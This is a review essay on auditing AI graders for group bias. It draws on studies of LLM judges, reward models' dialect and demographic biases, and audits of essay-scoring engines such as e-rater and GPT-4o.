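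In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges from nine companies, collecting about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They compared the judges' verdicts with reference labels on three benchmarks, repeated the runs, and swapped the order of the answers. The judges' preference for one position ranged from almost nothing to severe. The worst judge, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would have chosen it 50% of the time because of the swapping. Yet Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when asked again, so repeating a judgment does little to show whether it is biased.

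A judge's rank also depended on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on one benchmark and 20th on another. Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement with people makes a judge look better than it is, since 85% agreement on one benchmark corresponded to a kappa of only about .48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but correcting 85% for a chance rate of one third gives about .78. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which their raw figure leaves out.

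They recommend five checks before anyone uses a judge: correct agreement for chance, swap the order of the answers, repeat the runs, use at least two different kinds of benchmark, and look for position bias when a judge is extremely consistent. None of these checks involves groups of people. The study also doesn't cover differences between languages, since all three benchmarks are in English.

Length bias was tiny for every judge, with a correlation of about .01 at most between the difference in length and the verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added harmless filler to answers and found more length bias, measuring 0.55 for the weakest judge and about 0.13 for the better ones. Evidently, a property can seem unimportant in one test and matter in another, even one as easy to measure as length.

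Yang and colleagues tested whether newer or larger judges are better, using eight judges on four datasets. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next one up brought a clear improvement, and no judge was the most accurate on all four datasets. They therefore want anyone who reports a judge's scores to name the dataset, or the part of it, that was judged and to include tests for order and length bias. They divide the data by kind of task, but the same reporting rule could cover texts in different dialects. They also found that asking a judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote hardly helped, because the judge tended to make the same mistake each time, so voting probably wouldn't remove group errors either.

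Version changes can disrupt scoring more than any of this. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three LLMs score the same machine learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, all five version changes shifted the average essay score, by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

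Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new version of a judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of texts. If all scores have moved together, the developer can recalibrate them. If the order has changed, the developer has to score everything again, and if the judge no longer distinguishes good from bad, nobody should use it. The developer would also have to repeat a group audit for each version. The audit would need human scores, because a judge that gives nearly everyone the same score would pass a simple test for equal averages.

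### Audit the model and not its grader

One position is that a developer with a limited budget could check the grader only for ordinary accuracy and spend the rest on auditing the model. A language model has no race, gender or first language, but its users do, and it matters to them whether they get equally good service. For example, a parent who writes in a dialect might get worse advice about a child's fever than another parent. A grader's bias harms users only if it affects the service, and in that case an audit of the model should reveal it.

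*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a good example of the kind of audit this implies. An auditor sends requests to a deployed LLM to check whether it treats demographic groups equitably, for instance because a regulation requires it. The LLM answers yes or no, and the auditor calculates demographic parity, the difference between the groups' rates of yes. If an LLM that screens job applications approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the difference is 10 percentage points. The paper does not argue that graders can do without a group audit, so that part of the position is again a reconstruction.

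A 10-point difference would not by itself establish bias, because demographic parity does not use a human reference score and the applicants might differ in relevant ways.

The larger difficulty is that auditing free-text answers, such as advice about a fever, requires a grader that is fair across groups, whereas yes-or-no answers need no grader. If the auditor uses an LLM judge that marks down answers written in a dialect, the model will appear to serve speakers of that dialect badly even when its advice is equally good. A judge that is too generous to those answers could also conceal advice that is worse.

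A different objection, from Song and colleagues, is that fairness researchers already tend to examine only a model's final text, which doesn't show whether a bias came from the original training data, later training or the reward model. A developer needs to know the source to fix the problem. Song and colleagues also found no public dataset from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic that includes real user requests with demographic information, so auditing the model doesn't remove the need for group labels.

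### Ask first whose judgements the grader reproduces

The essay-scoring audit treats human scores as the standard. That is easier to defend when trained raters apply a published rubric than when people rate how offensive a joke is. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's joke from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very offensive). Eighty of them give it a 2, and the other twenty, who belong to the group the joke is about, give it a 4. The average is 2.4. A second panel with equal numbers from each group, rating the same way, would average 3. A grader that returns 2.4 would match the first panel's average but be 0.6 points below the second's.

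Comparing a grader's scores with human scores cannot settle which panel of people to use. The developer has to decide whose judgement should count before an audit can be very informative. Otherwise a grader could pass or fail based on how closely it matches the views of whoever happened to be recruited.

Sachdeva and Boudol support much of this. They think evaluators neglect "who sets the measurement scale", especially for subjective rubrics on which people can reasonably disagree. Earlier research on the hate speech data they used had found that people rate a comment differently when it targets a group they identify with. All nine LLMs more readily judged comments hateful than the median human rater did. Whether that is a mistake depends on which people the LLMs should agree with.

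Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the LLMs' ratings alone, and it put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rank correlation .916). But the LLMs set a much higher bar for rating a comment as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide. The same score can therefore mean different things on two scales that rank texts almost identically.

They settled whose scale to use and audited for group differences in the same paper, but they do not say that a developer must settle the scale first. The case for settling it first is strongest for offensiveness, humour or political balance, and weak for computer code that either passes its tests or fails.

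### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

- Which people can a developer link a model output to? The essay-scoring audit needs someone to stand in for the essay's author, and those who would audit only the model doubt that anyone but the user can.
- What have group audits of essay scoring found? Large or frequent errors would strengthen the case for copying the audit, and small or rare ones would favour sticking to properties such as length and order.
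- When is a difference from human scores an error? An auditor who trusts the raters will answer differently from one who thinks the wrong people did the rating.
- What can an auditor do when group labels are missing or unreliable? This matters most to anyone who wants the same audit, but also to anyone who wants to compare the service that different users get.
- When does a group-linked grading error change a conclusion about a model? If it seldom does, a developer has less reason to pay for the audit.

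## Which people a model output can be linked to

In a writing test, the same student writes the essay, receives the score and is harmed if the score is unfair. A record of that student's first language therefore describes the person in all three roles.

In model evaluation, the writer of the text, the recipient of the score, and the people who bear the consequences of a wrong score are three different parties. Suppose a developer tests a new chatbot on a question about a small child's fever. The chatbot writes the answer, and the developer receives the score and uses it to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. If the score is wrong and the developer releases a worse chatbot, the consequences fall on parents and children.

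A model output has no human author, but researchers can invent one for a test. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), researchers put a sentence such as "I am a woman." in front of an answer and tested whether reward models changed their preferences. They acknowledge that people don't normally write this way. The test can show that a reward model reacts to the words, but no woman wrote the answer or depends on its score, so any unfairness would have to affect real people in some other way.

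A chatbot conversation often involves several real people. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) separates the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a study from OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues give the example of Lakisha, who uses a chatbot to write a job reference for Emily. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the user, here Lakisha, and contrast it with fairness towards people whom an AI system ranks or assesses, such as loan applicants. An auditor could record Lakisha's group or Emily's, and each choice would test for a different problem.

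At least four things can link an output to a group of people: the person who wrote the prompt, the language variety the output uses, the people it describes, and the people the model will serve.

### The person who wrote the prompt

A chatbot's answers to one group's prompts may get lower scores than its answers to another's because the group asked harder questions or because the chatbot gave it worse answers. The difference is a grading error only if the grader scored equally good answers differently.

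Equal quality means that each person gets an equally correct and useful answer to what they asked, which sometimes requires different answers. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the person concerned is black or white, or female or male. A language model labelled each pair under a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. By these labels, both people should get the same advice in 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions. In 379 pairs the right answer depends on the group, for instance because a health risk differs, and in the remaining 466 either approach is acceptable.

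The best evidence that chatbots do not always manage this comes from questions with known answers. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025) hired 13 speakers of African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that the researchers call African American Vernacular English. The speakers rewrote 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning from standard English into AAL, keeping every number and condition. Other AAL speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAL checked that no essential information had changed. In the resulting benchmark, ReDial, both versions of a problem have the same correct answer.

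On average, the models solved 59.7% of the standard English problems and 52.9% of the AAL ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 71.6%. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, fell only from 89.2% to 86.6%. The gap was widest on planning problems, where the average fell from 30.2% to 21.2%. Asking models to rephrase the problem in standard English first did not close the gap. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) also found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by up to 20% when they put the questions into other dialects of English. They traced most of the loss to three grammatical features, including leaving out "is" or "are".

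Lin and colleagues ran their tests in late 2024, so the gaps may well be different in current models. But the results show why a lower grade for answers to AAL prompts may be correct. Suppose two graders mark the answers to the ReDial problems as right or wrong:

| | Answers to standard English prompts marked right | Answers to AAL prompts marked right | Group gap | Gap change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
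| Known correct answers | 59.7% | 52.9% | 6.8 points | |
| Grader 1 | 60% | 53% | 7 points | 0.2 points |
| Grader 2 | 60% | 60% | 0 points | −6.8 points |

Grader 1 is nearly perfect on this measure. Grader 2 gives the two groups of prompts the same average score, so its scores don't show that the chatbot serves AAL speakers worse. An auditor who checked only for equal average scores would approve Grader 2 and reject Grader 1.

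The essay audit therefore applies to this link with some changes. The group label has to describe the person who wrote the prompt, while the human raters score the chatbot's answer. As in essay scoring, the auditor compares the gap between groups in the AI grader's scores with the gap in the human raters' scores. Correct answers can replace the raters for mathematics and code, but somebody has to judge advice about a fever.

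The grader is often another language model. Eloundou and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same prompts with different user names, so neither group's questions were harder. An LLM judge then scored the responses on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. They found no statistically significant differences in quality between responses to women's and men's names, or between responses to names associated with different races, but this is reassuring only if the judge treats the groups alike.

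Their experience with a related task suggests that this is worth checking. They also asked the judge whether pairs of responses showed harmful stereotypes. At first they told it which response had gone to which group, and it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the groups, which is a contradiction. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. The judge's stereotype ratings agreed strongly with those of human raters on gender but less well on race. A judge can evidently be good enough to audit a chatbot for one kind of group difference but not for another.

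Swapping names also leaves out differences in what people ask and how they write, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. ReDial covers some of the differences in how people write but not in what they ask, because everyone gets the same problems.

### The language variety of the output

A grader might also score text in one dialect or language lower than text in another. This is the closest parallel to essay scoring, because the cue is in the scored text, as when an engine marks down a learner's essay for odd prepositions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that in several earlier studies, LLM judges that scored one text at a time tended to give lower scores to text in languages with little training data.

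Here, two texts are equal in quality if each conveys the same content equally well to people who read its language variety. An auditor can use matched pairs in which one text is a translation of the other. If the translation is as good as the original, the group gap in a fair human rater's scores should be zero, so any gap in the machine's scores is a gap change. The essay audit then applies almost directly, but a flaw in the translation can look like bias in the grader.

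In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used this method to test 17 reward models on AAL and what they call White Mainstream English. They started from RewardBench, a benchmark in which every prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 examples. People chose the better answer in only some of these, so the study's "human preferences" are only partly human judgments. In the other examples, the benchmark's builders paired an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model and counted the strong model's as better.

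The researchers translated each prompt and both answers into AAL with software. Ten rules change the grammar, turning "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and ten more change spellings to reflect pronunciation. In earlier work, AAL speakers found each grammar rule acceptable at least 91.4% of the time and rated the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

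In the main test, a reward model was right if it scored the better answer above the worse one. All 17 models were right less often in African American Language than in mainstream English. Their accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model, one of the most accurate, fell from 89% to 85%.

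Some of the individual mistakes are serious. On the question about the partner's PIN, one reward model preferred a refusal in mainstream English but the answer "1234" in AAL. In mainstream English, another model preferred a sympathetic answer that suggested a vet to someone asking where to have a sick dog put down, but in AAL it preferred a flat refusal to help.

A general penalty on AAL can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because both answers in a pair are in the same dialect and the penalty would lower their scores equally. The test resembles the part of the essay audit that checks whether machine and human scores agree equally well in each group. It changes the dialect of the prompt and the answers together, so it doesn't show which change reduced the reward models' accuracy more.

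In a second test, Mire and colleagues checked whether reward models generally score AAL lower, by comparing each answer's score with that of its translation. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. (These come from paired tests, so they are not comparable with the .10 limit for group SMDs.) The result did not hold for 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly AAL tweets that people had translated into mainstream English. On those pairs, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference.

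The two results are hard to reconcile. The tweets had no prompts, so the reward models were scoring them in a situation they had not been trained for. But the software's AAL contains spellings such as "deh", "rememba" and "divusity", and a reward model may be penalising what look like typing errors. A control in mainstream English with as many misspellings would help to show whether the models penalise the dialect or the spelling.

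Lin and colleagues ran a similar control on chatbots. They added typing errors to the standard English problems until the text was as hard for a model to predict as AAL is. The larger models still did worse on real AAL. Lin and colleagues also found that rule-based dialect lowered performance less than rewriting by AAL speakers did, apparently because the rules miss habits of phrasing, such as "wrap it up" for encoding an answer. So the translations in *Rejected Dialects* could exaggerate the problem through odd spelling or understate it by leaving out natural phrasing. The loss of accuracy seems fairly reliable, since it appeared in every reward model, but its size in real AAL is uncertain.

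In their third test, Mire and colleagues checked whether reward models score answers higher when they match the prompt's dialect. All 17 models scored mainstream English answers to AAL prompts higher than AAL answers to the same prompts, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. They also scored mainstream answers higher when the prompt was in mainstream English, so they steer conversations towards mainstream English whichever dialect the user writes in.

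This is less clearly an error. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Someone who writes in AAL may want the chatbot to understand AAL without imitating it. The accuracy test avoids this difficulty because nobody wants a correct answer to be rejected for its dialect.

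How often this link matters depends on how often chatbots write in dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models it tested tended to continue AAL text in standard English. In an ordinary evaluation, very few outputs may be in AAL, so a grader's bias against them would hardly affect the average score. The bias would matter much more for a chatbot that people have asked to write in dialect, or for a comparison between languages.

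### The people the output describes

A model output can be linked to the person it describes, such as an applicant named Emily in a reference letter. If a grader gives lower scores to letters about women than to equally good letters about men, and a developer uses that grader to improve a letter-writing tool, the tool may harm applicants who never used it.

Equal quality means that changing the described person's group should not change the score unless the group is relevant to the task. A letter should be as accurate and persuasive about Emily as about a man with the same record. The essay audit can be adapted to test this by using group labels for the person the text describes instead of its author. Sachdeva and Boudol grouped social media comments by the people the comments targeted. An auditor could similarly group letters by the people they describe and compare the grader's scores with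 human ones.

Images make the comparison easier, because software can change a person's apparent race or gender and leave the rest of the picture much the same. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used three collections of such matched images to test widely used reward models for image generators. These score how good an image looks or how well it fits a description. For each reward model, the researchers fitted a regression:

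score = b0 + b1 × race + b2 × gender + b3 × (race and gender combined)

If a reward model's scores did not depend on race or gender, b1, b2 and b3 would all be close to zero. Every reward model tested favoured some groups. HPS and ImageReward generally gave images of white people the highest scores. VQAScore ranked white people above Black people when the description was positive and below them when it was negative. An auditor who averaged VQAScore's results over all the descriptions might find almost no difference between the groups, even though the model linked Black people with negative words.

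Scores for pictures of people at work also followed the share of women in each occupation in US employment statistics. This looks like an error, because a picture of a male nurse fits the description "nurse" as well as a picture of a female one. But several of these reward models were trained on human preferences, and human raters might score the pictures the same way. An audit that used those raters as the standard could miss the error, while matched images can reveal it without any human scores.

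Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted images to raise their scores from the reward models HPS or ImageReward, using descriptions that did not mention race. Afterwards, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as white.

For text, Demir and colleagues used the Skywork reward model to score the same reply twice, changing only the race or gender in the prompt. They used prompts for which race or gender should make no difference, and replies that mentioned neither. The reply scored higher under the white version of the prompt 69.0% of the time, by 0.243 points on average, and under the male version 73.8% of the time, by 0.236 points.

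This looks like a clear bias, but part of it may mean nothing. Most reward models learn from a rule known as Bradley-Terry, which uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. For a better answer y₁ and a worse answer y₂ to prompt x, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the reward and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Any constant added under prompt x cancels out, so training does nothing to keep scores for different prompts on one scale. A constant advantage of 0.24 for white or male prompts would therefore do no more harm in training than five extra points for every physics answer.

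Demir and colleagues also found a difference that no such constant can explain. Being under the white prompt raised a reply's score by 0.331 points if the chatbot had written the reply for that prompt, but by only 0.153 if it had written the reply for the black prompt. If the prompt only added a constant, the two gains would be equal. The reward model apparently gives higher scores to replies tailored to the group in the prompt, even when the group is irrelevant. The same pattern appeared for gender, where the gains were 0.379 and 0.088.

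An auditor who compares only average scores can easily miss this kind of preference. Suppose a grader favours letters that praise women for warmth and men for achievement. If the tool writes such letters, those about women and men may both average 8 out of 10. To detect the preference, the auditor would have to swap the names and pronouns between Emily's letter and a man's, and see whether the scores change.

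### The people the model will serve

The people who matter most are often those who will use the model after its release, or who depend on someone who does, like the child with a fever. Equal quality would then mean that people from each group get equally good help with what they need, and a group gap would mean that some groups get worse help.

The essay audit does not apply to this link, because most of these people have not written a prompt yet and there is no text to score for them. A developer can collect requests from a sample of each group and have human raters and the grader score the answers, but that audit again links each output to the person who wrote the prompt.

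A grader can also be perfectly fair while the evaluation still favours the majority. Suppose two chatbots receive accurate scores on prompts from two groups, and group B supplies 10% of the prompts:

| | Group A's prompts | Group B's prompts | Average over all prompts | Average with equal weight for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 7.70 | 6.50 |
| Chatbot 2 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 7.63 | 7.35 |

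Chatbot 1 scores higher on the usual average, although it serves group B much worse. A group audit of the grader would find nothing wrong, because the scores are right. The problem is how the developer combines them. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) notes that for search engines and recommendation systems, too, an average over everyone mainly reflects how well a system works for the largest group, so evaluators may want to report each group separately or change the weights.

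Even a careful test of a model's answers doesn't show how they affect people. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports unreliable information and condescending replies for some users. According to Eloundou and colleagues, the study added invented user profiles to multiple-choice questions and found that GPT-4 was less accurate when the profile described someone with less education or weaker English. The study did not measure the effect on actual users, who might notice a wrong answer, ask again or give up.

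### Academic fields as groups

Song and colleagues argue that researchers who swap a name or a gender in their tests assume that everyone asks the same questions, whereas a physicist and an economist mostly ask different ones. That is a fair criticism of much of the research on the prompt writer, and it is why they compared reward models' scores for abstracts from eight academic fields.

The abstracts came from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. To keep the fields apart, Song and colleagues took only papers listed under a single subject category. They defined a reward model as fair if the average rewards of any two fields differ by no more than a small tolerance:

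|mean reward for field A − mean reward for field B| ≤ tolerance

This limits the group gap, not the gap change, so it depends on the assumption that abstracts from every field are equally good. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* calls the general version of this assumption "we're all equal", and notes that a difference in outcomes can show where discrimination may be happening but is often not enough to prove it.

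Field accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores for the least affected reward model and about 18% for the most affected. These percentages follow from the F-statistics that Song and colleagues report for each model, which ranged from 70 to 518 with 16,000 abstracts. An F-statistic compares the variation between fields with the variation within them, and is close to 1 if field makes no difference. The pattern was also similar across most models. Average scores by field from Nemotron, the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench, correlated above .8 with those from five of the other seven, but negatively with the remaining two.

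Song and colleagues take the similarity as a sign of systematic unfairness, but it could equally reflect a real difference in what the reward models score. They argue that experts wrote the abstracts, so all should at least get full marks for correctness and coherence. But a reward model scores how well a text answers a prompt, and the prompt here contained only the paper's title. A title such as "Minimum wages and youth employment in Spain" reveals much of what the abstract will say, while "A note on a conjecture of Erdős" reveals very little. If economics papers more often have informative titles, their abstracts may answer the prompt better, even if economists write no better than mathematicians.

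The other problem is that Bradley-Terry training does not fix the level of rewards between prompts. No two fields share a prompt, so part of the difference between fields may be arbitrary. Because reward models use different scales, Song and colleagues divide the largest difference between two fields by the overall average reward. This makes the problem worse, because adding a constant to every reward changes the result. Suppose there are two fields, with average rewards of 1 and 2. The difference is 1 and the overall average is 1.5, so the measure is 67%. If someone adds 10 to every reward, the averages become 11 and 12 and the measure falls to about 9%, although the reward model still ranks every pair of answers as before.

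The published values run from 9.78% to 262.89%, except for one of −111.52%, presumably because that reward model's average was below zero. Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are also the fairest, since the two at the top of RewardBench have the smallest values. Nemotron is one of those two, at 12.49%. But its F-statistic is the second highest of the eight, which makes it one of the least fair by that measure, and field accounts for about 16% of the variation in its scores.

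Even with a better scale and equally good abstracts, the study could not support a conclusion about race or gender. Song and colleagues define the fields as occupational groups and do not test race or gender, but they present the results as unfairness between demographic groups, which a reader could easily take to include both. Suppose a reward model gives each of 2,000 economics abstracts 2 points and each of 2,000 physics abstracts 1 point. If women wrote 35% of the economics abstracts and 20% of the physics ones, women's abstracts average 1.64 and men's 1.45, although the reward model scored women and men in the same field identically. A bias against women within every field could also exist without changing the differences between fields.

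The study could still be useful if researchers put a factual error into a copy of each paper's abstract and checked how often a reward model prefers the original. Both texts would answer the same prompt, so any constant specific to that prompt would cancel out. If the errors were equally easy to spot, a lower success rate in physics than in economics would suggest that the reward model is less accurate on physics, which would matter to physicists who use chatbots. A similar test for women or Black researchers would require abstracts whose authors had reported their gender or race, and comparisons within the same field.

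## What group audits of essay scoring have found

Writing tests keep a record of who wrote each text, which Song and colleagues lacked. ETS researchers were using such records by 1999, when Burstein and Chodorow found that an early version of e-rater scored Chinese speakers higher than human raters did, and Arabic and Spanish speakers lower. Audits like this take time and money, so it matters to AI developers whether they find errors that overall agreement misses. Some have, and the largest such error was in an engine with almost perfect overall figures.

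### e-rater on the GRE and TOEFL

The GRE is an admissions test for postgraduate courses. Test-takers wrote two essays, an issue essay giving their view on a general topic and an argument essay criticising someone else's reasoning. Before using e-rater on the test, ETS compared the program's scores with those of two human raters on more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007.

In ETS's published results, e-rater easily passed the overall checks. Its average score differed from the human average by 0.01 standard deviations on issue essays and 0.02 on argument essays, against a limit of 0.15. On issue essays, its scores agreed with a human rater's more closely than a second human rater's did.

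The comparison by group, however, showed that e-rater's issue scores for test-takers in China were up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than the raters', six times the limit for a group. For African American test-takers, e-rater's argument scores were up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than the raters'. No other group showed a substantial difference.

Comparing overall averages could hardly have revealed this, because ETS calibrates e-rater so that its average score matches the human average. When one group's scores are too high, everyone else's are slightly too low on average. For example, if people in China made up a tenth of the sample and e-rater scored them 0.60 too high, an error of only about −0.07 for everyone else would bring the overall difference to zero.

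*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014), a summary of a 2012 study, likewise reports nearly identical average machine and human scores for most groups. On issue essays from mainland China, however, e-rater's average was 3.74 and the human raters' was 3.29, almost half a point apart on a six-point scale. The difference was much smaller in other Asian countries and in Taiwan, where people also speak Chinese, so the researchers doubted that language was the cause. They suspected coaching schools in mainland China, which encouraged students to memorise long passages of general, grammatically correct text. Human raters mark such passages down as off-topic, but e-rater could not recognise them. The difference was smaller on argument essays, where memorised passages are harder to use, which is consistent with this explanation.

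According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, e-rater also tended to inflate TOEFL scores for students from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Either memorised passages were common in their essays too, or something else was raising the scores.

ETS researchers later looked for other causes. In *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups* (2014), Ramineni, Williamson and Weng concluded that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors, tended to overvalue long essays and occasionally undervalued content. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (2018), Ramineni and Williamson found a more basic difference. Human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features.

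A human rater might give an essay that ignores the question at most a 2, however good its English. In e-rater's sum, length and correct grammar can make up for the missing content, so the same essay might get a 4. This would explain high scores for memorised passages. It is less clear why e-rater gave African American test-takers an average of 3.1 on argument essays when human raters gave them 3.3. One guess is that some of them wrote short essays with good content. Ramineni and Williamson also considered whether the fault lay with e-rater, the human raters or both.

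### Smaller differences on the GMAT and in American schools

*Fairness of Automated Essay Scoring of GMAT® AWA* (Guo, 2009) examined IntelliMetric, the engine then used to score essays on the GMAT, a business school admissions test. A British test-taker had written in, worried that the engine might penalise non-American English. The paper investigated this and also checked five other groups: people with English as a second language, women, and Asian, African and Latin American US citizens.

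For each group, Guo drew 300 people at random and matched them with people from a comparison group on ten variables, including the human essay score, other test scores, age and work experience. If two groups write equally well according to human raters, a fair engine should give them about the same average. IntelliMetric did so in all six comparisons. For instance, it gave people with English as a second language an average of 4.39 and their matches 4.37.

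Guo's null result is real, but the study could have missed differences that a programme would now act on. Guo chose the sample size to detect a difference of 0.2 points, a sixth of a standard deviation. On the same assumptions, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, the usual limit for a group. Guo also excluded test-takers if the engine and the human rater had disagreed by more than a point on an essay, because another human had then intervened in the score. This removed the essays where the engine's worst errors would be.

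The matched groups' human scores also differed slightly. With those differences subtracted, IntelliMetric favoured women over men by 0.08 points and white over African American test-takers by 0.07. Both results could easily be due to chance in groups of 300.

*Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024), a larger study of schoolchildren, found differences of similar size in the same directions. Kwako and Ormerod work for Cambium Assessment, whose engine scores the Texas tests. They used PERSUADE, a public collection of about 25,000 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. They trained XLNet, a language model from 2019, to predict the human scores and tested it on 10,356 other essays.

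Overall, XLNet matched human scores closely, with an SMD of −0.01 and a QWK of .864, compared with .745 between two human raters on these essays. But among students with the same human score, Kwako and Ormerod found that XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys and Black students 0.07 lower than white students. Both differences were statistically significant, and the gender gap favoured girls on every topic they analysed.

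Students still learning English received automated scores 0.10 lower than other students with the same human score. The difference was not statistically significant, but they scored lower on every topic where the comparison was possible, by 0.09 to 0.37. Economically disadvantaged students also scored 0.10 lower, which was not significant either.

Kwako and Ormerod conclude that XLNet slightly magnified the group differences already present in the human scores. However, noise in the human scores could have produced much of this effect, because comparing students with the same noisy score can create a false difference between groups. White students averaged 3.42 in this collection and Black students 3.12. Noise alone could produce a difference of up to 0.08 points between Black and white students with the same human score if the human scores are about as reliable as a single rater's, or about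 0.04 points if they are as reliable as an average of two raters. The observed difference of 0.07 standard deviations is probably also about 0.07 points, so XLNet may have added little or nothing.

The researchers also tested how well XLNet could predict a student's group from an essay. They trained a version of it for this purpose. On every topic except one with only seven test essays, it predicted gender with a kappa of .16 to .32 and whether a student was Black with a kappa of at most .21. It predicted whether a student was an English learner much better on one topic, distance learning, with a kappa of .77. On that topic, the features XLNet used for scoring predicted this nearly as well, with a kappa of .75.

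XLNet may have made these guesses partly by detecting weak essays, since English learners had lower human scores on average. And even if an engine's features contain information about a group, the engine may not use it when scoring. But an engine that cannot identify a group's members may still need a group audit. On an essay topic about a supposed face on Mars, XLNet could not identify English learners at all, yet it scored them 0.33 standard deviations lower than other students with the same human score.

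### How GPT-4o narrowed a gap by penalising one group

*Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024), from ETS, was the first prominent audit of a general-purpose language model. Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o the human raters' scoring guide, but no example essays, and had it score 13,121 essays from a later version of the PERSUADE collection. The figures below come from their June 2024 draft, which The Hechinger Report described.

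| | Human mean | GPT-4o mean | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American students | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| All students | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

GPT-4o lowered the average score by about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students and by about 1.1 points for Asian American students, though it was not given the students' race. Johnson and Zhang did not consider the extra deduction terribly large, but they thought it was too large to ignore and told the reporter that it "doesn't seem fair".

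Asian American students had the highest scores from both human raters and GPT-4o, but the extra deduction reduced their lead over the overall average from 0.6 points to 0.4. An auditor who checked only whether GPT-4o had widened the differences between groups would have passed it, and might have praised it for making the results more equal.

Auditors should therefore check for changes in either direction and include groups with high average scores. Under Assuncao's 2026 proposal, auditors count only differences that harm a chosen group of concern. They would catch this error if they had chosen Asian Americans, but they might well choose only groups that usually do badly.

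Johnson and Zhang don't know what caused the extra deduction. One possible cause is that GPT-4o hardly ever gave top marks. Human raters gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave only three essays that score. It also gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that human raters had given a 5. A group with many excellent essays would lose more points from this, so at least part of the deduction may come from how GPT-4o used the scale. Including a few example essays in the prompt might have reduced the deduction.

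The result also shows that an audit can reveal problems that a programme's overall figures don't, even when those figures are bad. Adding 0.9 points to every score would correct the overall average but leave Asian American students' scores about 0.2 points below the human scores on average.

Some experiments give the model the group label directly. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a 2025 review of research on language models in education, describes one whose prompts mentioned an eighth-grade student's race, economic status and type of school. ChatGPT 3.5 changed its writing scores in response, and the order of the prompts in the conversation also affected the scores. This is a reason to keep such information out of a scoring prompt. Johnson and Zhang's audit is closer to normal use, because a scoring engine usually receives only the essay.

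### First language, dialect and French essays

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download, after fine-tuning it on 480 English test essays with human scores. The audit used 12,100 other essays written for the TOEFL in 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The public version of these essays includes only a low, medium or high score band for each essay, not its exact human score.

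Gemma put 77.8% of the essays in the correct band, with a QWK of .702, just above the usual minimum of .70. Its accuracy was similar across the writers' first languages, from 75.6% for Italian to 79.8% for Turkish. An auditor who compared only agreement by group would probably have found no problem.

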